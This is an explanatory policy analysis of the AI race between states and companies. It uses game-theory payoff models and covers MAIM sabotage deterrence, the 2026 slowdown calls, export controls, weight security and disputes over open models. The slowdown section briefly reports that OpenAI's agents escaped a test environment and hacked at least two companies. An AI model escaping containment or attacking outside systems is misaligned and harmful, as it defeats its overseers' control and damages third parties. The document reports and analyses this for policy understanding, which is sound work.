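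Inspectors could keep their findings private and tell each company only whether the others were complying with the agreement. This would reveal much less about the gap between them than full test scores would, so rivals could get the assurance they need to slow down without learning exactly how close they are.

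## Should a state or company race if it believes that being first is decisive?

A state or company that believes the winner will take everything may still do better by holding back. Whether it does depends on how bad a disaster would be, how much racing raises the chance of one, and what its rival will do.

### A two-player example

Suppose two players (states or companies) each choose whether to race towards advanced AI or pause until they can build it safely. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and is between 0 and 1. A disaster is worth −*C* to each player, where *C* is the harm it does them.

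If anyone races, the probability of disaster is 15%. If both pause, each later has an even chance of winning safely. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and a lone racer always finishes first. These numbers are only for illustration. They give each player the following expected payoffs:

| Player's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 − *W*/2 | 0.85(1 − *W*) − 0.15*C* |
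| Race | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.85(1 − *W*/2) − 0.15*C* |

If the rival races, racing is better than pausing by 0.425*W*, so it is the best reply whenever *W* is above zero. The risk of disaster is 15% whether or not the player pauses, so pausing only gives up the chance of winning.

Against a rival that pauses, racing creates the risk. It pays only if 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 1 − *W*/2, which means

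*W* > 0.3(1 + *C*)

If *C* is 1, *W* must be above 0.6. If *C* is 3, it would have to be above 1.2, which is impossible. With *W* at 0.8, the payoffs are:

| Outcome | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lone racer | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Pauser facing a racer | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Both race | 0.36 | 0.06 |

When *C* is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 0.36 instead of the 0.60 it would get if both paused. When *C* is 3, mutual pausing is stable, because a player that raced alone would get 0.40 instead of 0.60. Mutual racing is also stable, so pausing is the better bet only if a player thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause.

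Even someone who is certain that being first is decisive (*W* = 1) should not race against a pausing rival if *C* is above about 2.3. At *W* = 1 a safe loss is worth 0, so the gap between a safe loss and a disaster is then more than 2.3 times the gap between winning and a safe loss. Some people would not rate a disaster as that much worse than losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". For an official who thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, *C* is 0 and *W* is 1, and racing is always the better choice.

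The result also depends on the 15% risk. If racing brings a risk *r*, the condition becomes *W* > 2*r*(1 + *C*). At a risk of 5%, racing against a pauser is worthwhile even when *C* is 3, provided *W* is above 0.4. So two players who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions if one is more optimistic about safety.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer independently had a 15% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 28% when both raced. With *C* at 3, pausing would then be the best choice even if the other side races. "Someone else will build it anyway" is a good reason to race only if one more racer makes little difference to the risk.

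### What fuller models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The first to reach advanced AI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

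(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *c* is larger, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. Suppose *A* is 100 and *B* is 40. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, the temptation is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. If it raises the chance only to 55%, the temptation is worth 3. So even a government that considers the prize enormous has little reason to accelerate unless doing so makes it much more likely to win.

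In a second version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody reaches advanced AI, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. Let *G* be what each earns per round when both are cautious, and *F* what a lone accelerator earns. Mutual caution is stable if

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *G* − *F*

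With a temptation of 18 and a cost of 10, the left side rises from about 0.9 when *p* is 90% to 8 when *p* is 50%. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as advanced AI gets closer. Because better models attract customers, *F* is probably larger than *G* at present, which makes restraint even harder.

The threat of retaliation can keep both countries cautious if each would respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently. This can work if *p* is high enough and both do better in the meantime if both are cautious than if both accelerate. But a country can retaliate only if it notices that the other has sped up.

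Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the risk. If they disagree, the less worried government can cause both to accelerate. If the temptation is 18 and one government puts the cost at 5 while the other puts it at 25, the first will accelerate whatever the second does. The second will then accelerate too, because in this model that is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates.

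*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs and 15% risk as the two-player example, which is a limiting case of its model. In the full model, one state may start ahead, and a lone racer may still lose. The chance of winning depends on the capability lead as it does in the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with 1/*σ* as the decisiveness, so luck matters more when *σ* is larger. Racing against a pauser has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability. If *σ* is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The pauser still wins the other 18% of the time, and does so safely, so pausing can be the best reply even to a racer if *C* is high enough.

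Their formulas produce these results:

| Rivals | *W* | *σ* | Both race if *C* is | In between | Both pause if *C* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | both race or both pause | above 8.9 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | both race or both pause | above 2.2 |
| Equal | 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | both race or both pause | above 5.9 |
| Leader wins 88% of the time on equal terms | 1 | 0.1 | below 1.4 | leader pauses, laggard races | above 3.6 |

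In the last row, the leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard gambles because it has little to lose. So a leader that slows down because it feels secure may tempt its rival to speed up.

In the equations, *σ* only brings the outcome closer to a coin toss, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The second row therefore shows that states are more willing to pause when a small advantage doesn't settle the race.

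Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more realistic. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but the polls are American and don't show how China's leaders would weigh a disaster against losing the race. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

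*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also from RAND, presents the most pessimistic of these models. In its basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all make this worse. Repeated play can support restraint, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee it. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only after he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

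### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard, partly for the sake of safety. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can spend some of its lead on making AI safe. The United States could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. In the two-player example, this amounts to believing that *W* is close to 1 and that China will race whatever the United States does.

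One argument for speed is that faster AI development could improve strategic stability. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has a paper on this in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues cite Kreps among those who think that advanced AI might reduce conflicts caused by misperception and miscalculation. If so, the world would have a reason to develop advanced AI sooner, but it wouldn't matter much which country was first.

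For companies, the argument is that a careful developer should stay near the front to influence the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its practices attract staff whom rivals also want. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

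A careful company can lose the safety benefit of joining a race if its presence makes a rival hurry. Suppose that the careful company's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's would have a 20% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the rival hurries and its risk rises to 30%, the overall risk returns to 20%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that a company could encourage good practices from second place.

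### The case against racing

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, regulation slows innovation a lot, and the lead adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

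He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is good evidence against giving up permanent safeguards for a temporary commercial lead. It is less persuasive to someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because they think even a temporary lead would be decisive.

Abiri argues that clear regulation can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Rules that clarify who is liable for an accident might indeed place little burden on developers. But a compulsory wait before training a model delays developers by design, so its supporters can't promise that it won't burden them.

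Rendall and colleagues, responding to Aschenbrenner, argue that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence. Even if it didn't, the United States would still have to intimidate China into accepting an American safety regime, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly might help a would-be dictator inside the United States. They also argue that a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

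*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, questions how much a country would gain by winning. The winner would have to turn its AI into wealth, power and influence by using it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this might sometimes be unworkable. If winning is therefore worth less (a smaller *W*), the temptation to race is also smaller.

Even so, CNAS wants the United States to keep competing. It recommends keeping American technology out of China's AI programme and running an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing advanced AI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal advanced AI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country that comes second can recover.

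### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from racing by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, attack the power supply of its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expected this response, none would try to gain dominance.

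Such a threat doesn't have to be certain to work. In the two-player example with *W* at 0.8 and *C* at 1, a lone racer expects 0.70 and a pauser 0.60. Suppose that sabotage succeeds half the time, returns both sides to an even chance of a safe win, and destroys equipment worth 0.10 to the racer. The racer's expected payoff is then

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.60

which is no better than pausing. A state with *W* at 1 and *C* at 0 would be harder to deter. The damage would have to be worth 0.35, so the states most determined to win would need the most violent threats.

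Critics doubt that states could make these threats work. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might stop it, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to start a war over what looks like harmless research. The threat would be more believable once an intelligence explosion was visibly under way, when a state might accept the kind of risk that the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

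That would be a dangerous time to rely on it. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM it has to respond to a rival's research, much of which is secret, and decide how much progress is too much. It could strike because of a false alarm, or wait until it was too late. Root's model is another reason for doubt, since both countries in its basic game carry out sabotage instead of only threatening it.

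Two other RAND proposals would make states less dependent on such threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, including attacks by adversaries that use AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. A state would have less reason to take risks to be first if it could survive losing the race.

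### What American and Chinese leaders say

American officials often talk as if the race were decisive. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall and colleagues). In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" (Abiri). Companies make the same case. In a submission to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

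American policy has been less consistent than these statements suggest. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to do this if it were convinced that the next few years would be decisive.

Chinese leaders publicly put less emphasis on winning. In July 2026, for example, Xi Jinping called for more sharing. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story that it is comes almost entirely from American actors. CNAS is more cautious, concluding that advanced AI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley. Some Chinese companies do aim for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced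 a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion of investment.

Public statements are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought it was about to win or lose. But if China isn't racing yet, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Trump and Xi did at least discuss AI in Beijing in May 2026 and tell their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

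### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

Several leading developers asked for help in slowing down during 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

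A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

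This is how players would behave if they preferred a joint pause to a race but didn't trust their rivals to join in. It doesn't prove they are sincere, because signing a letter takes little effort and someone who planned to cheat would also want others to pause. Pachocki went further in September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

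Amodei had previously dismissed substantially slowing AI as untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explains that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically and because the incident at OpenAI had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He also thinks extra time is more useful now than in 2023, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

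In November Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. They could keep working in the meantime, so the delay would be shorter than the wait. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as it would be without it, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w*(1 − 1/*k*)

days. If *k* is 2, a 90-day wait costs 45 days. If *k* is 10, it costs 81. The rule would therefore slow developers most when AI was speeding up research most, which is also when a lead might become decisive.

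If the law applied only to American companies, two 45-day delays would use up nearly all of the best Chinese open model's 93-day lag. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since they would slow down too. Amodei responds, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

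Anthropic has also started to slow down on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. The delay is a real sacrifice, because OpenAI needed only eight days to match Anthropic's last record on Epoch AI's index.

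In the basic two-player example, a player never benefits from pausing alone. Anthropic's delay makes more sense if every developer adds its own risk, or if other companies are likely to follow. A company can also bear a short delay more easily than a complete stop.

Critics doubt that Anthropic should be the one to set the pace. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites a Reuters report that the company's own waiting period is 14 days, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed legislation but thinks even Anthropic's best safety practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A legal waiting period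 would answer that objection better than a voluntary one, because a company can shorten its own as soon as a rival gets ahead.

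## What can governments and developers do to slow or widen diffusion?

If only American developers had to wait before using their best models, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The United States could keep more of its lead by also slowing diffusion, the spread of capabilities to those who did not have them first. Other policies try to speed up diffusion so that more people can use and study AI. Each measure affects only some of the channels through which capabilities spread.

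| Measure | Channel it acts on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Computing power | Smuggled and older chips, published methods |
| Controls on exporting weights | Transfer of closed models abroad | Published weights, distillation |
| Security against theft | Stolen weights and code | Distillation, papers, staff movement |
| Blocking distillation | Outputs of closed models | Open models as teachers, independent research |
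| Staged or restricted release | Public access | Theft, rediscovery |
| Keeping models internal | Outputs, public access | Theft, staff movement, rediscovery |
| Public support for open models | Weights and methods (widens them) | Shortage of chips |

### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls are meant to limit how large a model Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve.

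The clearest evidence of an effect comes from DeepSeek. Lawfare reports that the company tried and failed to train its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, then went back to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release. Moonshot ran short of chips for serving customers and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

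DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, and that this put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang (2026) report his remarks in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, along with his estimate that four Huawei chips match one of Nvidia's. Parrack's estimate of a ninefold American advantage is smaller but still very large.

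Export controls probably don't explain all of this gap. China's biggest technology companies put less than $40 billion into AI in 2025, while the four largest American ones put in $350 billion or more. The Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, but nobody knows how much more. Some restricted chips also reach China despite the controls, and DeepSeek still had enough Nvidia chips to finish V4. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months, but those developers have stayed close to the frontier.

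Amodei considers chip controls the most efficient way to stop an authoritarian government from overtaking the United States. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, he argues that China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips.

The controls cost American chipmakers sales and give China a reason to develop its own chips. They also make open release more attractive to Chinese companies. Cheung and Wang explain that publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve a model and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to it, which partly makes up for the chip shortage. The controls may therefore have sped up diffusion through open models while slowing it through chips.

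### Controls on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. It did not cover published weights or closed models weaker than the best open one, so each better open model would have reduced its scope. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

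In June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict access to models instead. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for all customers, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

The order showed that a government can cut off a closed model within a day. But it also cut off Americans, and within a week businesses turned to open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Z.ai. A longer ban might have won Chinese developers lasting customers.

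The export order may also have made developers more reluctant to warn about their own models. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics said Anthropic's warnings helped trigger it. A Financial Times count found that 5 in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI.

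### Protecting weights from theft

A company can make its weights harder to steal by keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access, and encrypting the files. It can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that store the weights. Slowing a one-gigabit-per-second connection to a hundredth of its speed would increase the time needed to steal a 2.8-terabyte model from about six hours to 26 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. Text is so compact that the slower connection could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second to customers.

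There is little public evidence of how well restrictions on access to model weights work against a determined state. The restrictions slow a company's own researchers, who need the weights for experiments, and make it harder to give outside evaluators access.

Punishing thieves works too slowly to protect a lead of a few months. Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to him, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), an Associated Press story. Penalties like these might deter other thieves, but anything Ding's companies learned from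 Google's files is now years old.

### Blocking distillation

Developers try to detect distillation from patterns in what accounts ask and how they connect, then close the suspected accounts or give them less useful answers. The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 should help, because it lists the models each Chinese company targeted and how the company disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

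Anthropic claims that distillers now have 90–99% less data to harvest. According to EconoTimes, it also reported that they were extracting 10 to 100 times less of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's measures forced some customers to update their software. They may also block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million.

These figures measure how much data distillers obtained, not how much worse their models became. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out in November. So there is no sign yet that blocking has made Moonshot fall further behind, though Moonshot could have trained the newer model on outputs it had already collected.

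Fedasiuk recommends sanctions against companies that commit fraud on an industrial scale to get model outputs. He opposes punishing distillation itself, since every AI laboratory uses it, and thinks existing law is sufficient. Fraud seems the right target, because fake accounts are much easier to prove than the origin of a model's abilities.

### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders?

Developers and governments also restrict access to prevent misuse, which would be a concern even if countries weren't racing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose that disclosure improves security only if it helps defenders prevent harm more than it helps attackers cause it.

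Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Those who gain most can apply an idea but not discover it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who benefits therefore depends on what the developer releases. A paper mainly helps skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

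A disclosure helps defenders if it tells them something new, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if a solution exists and is easy to distribute. Disclosures of software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Disclosures in other fields meet them less often. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design is even worse for defenders, because it helps people build bombs without helping anyone build better shelters.

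In 2019, both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which in security means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of the Brown University students who replicated the model objected that security disclosures are often delayed by only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software is misleading, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Tools that detect AI-written text can also help attackers, who can use them to discard text that would be caught. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

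They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, since everyone could use it. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a profession that can agree on a rule, but it is harder for a single developer to follow when a foreign competitor it can't influence is about to release a similar model.

The result of the test depends on the danger. Defenders can use a model that is good at hacking to find and fix flaws, although many organisations install fixes slowly. Amodei argues that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The case for keeping weights closed is therefore much stronger for models with dangerous biological skills.

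The test covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents, races between states, and the benefits of research for growth and health. A disclosure could pass the test and still shorten a careful developer's lead.

### Why waiting before release has value

A developer can't recall published weights, because it has no way to delete other people's copies. Anthropic could comply when the government ordered it to suspend Fable 5, but Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it.

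A developer that waits can still release its model later, so waiting has value when tests might reveal a danger. Suppose there is a small probability *p* that release would cause a net harm *H*, and that *w* months of testing would reveal the danger with probability *q*. If a safe release is worth *b* a month, waiting is worthwhile when roughly

*pqH* > *bw*

If *p* is 2%, *q* is 50% and testing takes three months, the harm must be more than 300 times the monthly benefit to justify the delay. A pandemic would easily exceed that threshold, but more spam probably wouldn't. The threshold is higher for a closed model because the developer could withdraw it and avoid part of the harm.

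Waiting also loses value once someone else releases an equally capable open model, because attackers can use that one instead. This is one reason Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He concedes that such testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest.

### Staged release and internal models

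Staged release gives defenders a head start, as when Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. It works best when defenders can fix the problem in the time available. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, outsiders built a similar model within months, and there was no simple fix for fake text. The developer also decides who counts as a defender, so small organisations and those in other countries may have to wait.

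Keeping a model internal goes further, because outsiders can't distil or misuse a model they can't reach. Thieves could still steal it, and departing staff could take ideas with them. The company gives up revenue that could pay for its next model, defenders get no help from it, and independent researchers can't check its safety. Nobody outside the leading companies can yet measure how much internal models lengthen a lead.

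### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 forced the American government to take a position on Chinese open models. The White House adviser David Sacks called the model's results "concerning" and blamed American regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Within days the administration was considering putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would require American firms to get a special licence to deal with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, saying officials had found "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones.

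GZERO Media reported that Moonshot denied distilling Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's withdrawal in June makes the accusation slightly less plausible, because the model was available for only about half of the 37 days between its release and K3's debut.

On 24 July a group led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against broad restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces it and lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI cheaply, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They admit that developers lose control of released weights, but say that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

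Many signatories of Huang's letter would profit from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips to run them, while companies that sell closed models would profit from restrictions. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that critics called this an attempt to use safety rules against competitors. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), OpenAI and Google then signed the letter, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined.

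Amodei agreed with the letter about access and competition, and opposed a ban. He pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. But he thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders, and wanted tests to settle the question.

The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) makes a stronger case for restriction, based on investment. It argues that American companies are spending about $700 billion this year on AI infrastructure because they expect it to earn enough to pay for the next advances, and that Chinese open models built partly by theft undermine this. That would be a serious loss if distillation explained most of those models' quality, but the evidence points to a smaller role. A ban would therefore mostly protect American companies from competition they should expect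 to face.

The US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek but did not adopt a general ban. The order dates from late July and became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and said it would take "all necessary measures" in response (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). An order like this may protect government data, but it barely affects diffusion, since everyone else can still download the models.

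Other countries have to decide whether to follow American restrictions. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to.

### China's policy on open release

China supports open models but is starting to control AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the rules would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology. The rules would not cover technology that is already public or foreigners' use of Chinese models through APIs, websites or apps.

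China's proposed rules would automatically grant licences to open-source releases, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration that lets them release models openly and license them overseas. The consultation on the proposal ran until 15 November, and the final rules could differ. The proposal would let Chinese developers keep publishing weights for now, but a licensing system would make it easier for the government to stop a particular release later.

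Beijing might well want to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. Cheung and Wang describe growing support among Chinese legal scholars for a tiered system. Under one proposal, developers would register basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment, and in principle not publish models that bear on national security.

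Cheung and Wang also explain why a government so concerned with control tolerates open weights. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, without depending on a company that could cut them off. An engineer at Z.ai told them that publishing the largest models changes little for security, because few people have the hardware to run them at scale and the United States already has better ones. That reasoning would fail if Chinese models took the lead, so the government may tolerate open weights only while Chinese models are behind.

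### Public support for open models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said that open models could become global standards and that the government should create a supportive environment for them. It let developers decide whether to release a model. The plan's main practical proposal was to give start-ups and academics better access to computing power, which Huang also requested in his letter a year later.

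To counter the influence China gains by spreading its technology, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) calls for stronger support for American open models, incentives for permissive licences, and adjusted export controls. Hsu similarly argues that America and its allies should respond to Chinese models with their own open models instead of a ban.

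American support has had little visible effect so far. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have released open models since the plan, but they had commercial reasons to, and the best Chinese open model is still about three months ahead of the best American one. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, developers have made more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. American subsidies would cost public money and would need to produce models at least as good as the Chinese ones, and Chinese developers could download the American models too.

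### A longer lead or wider access?

Several measures that protect a national lead also shut out people whose help the leading country needs. The June order covered all foreign nationals, which would include safety researchers in allied countries. Hiding a model's reasoning from distillers also hides it from researchers checking whether the model is planning to deceive its users. Tighter security around weights makes it harder for independent scientists to examine them.

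Chip controls involve less of this conflict because they don't stop anyone from studying a model that already exists. But they limit what Chinese safety researchers can test, and they push Chinese companies towards open release. The Action Plan combined tighter enforcement of chip controls with support for open models. This can work if computing power matters more than weights, but it works less well if a rival can save months of training by using an American open model.

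Developers can reduce the conflict by giving vetted outsiders secure access to closed models, including the models' full reasoning. But developers would still choose the outsiders unless a government or an independent body chose them.

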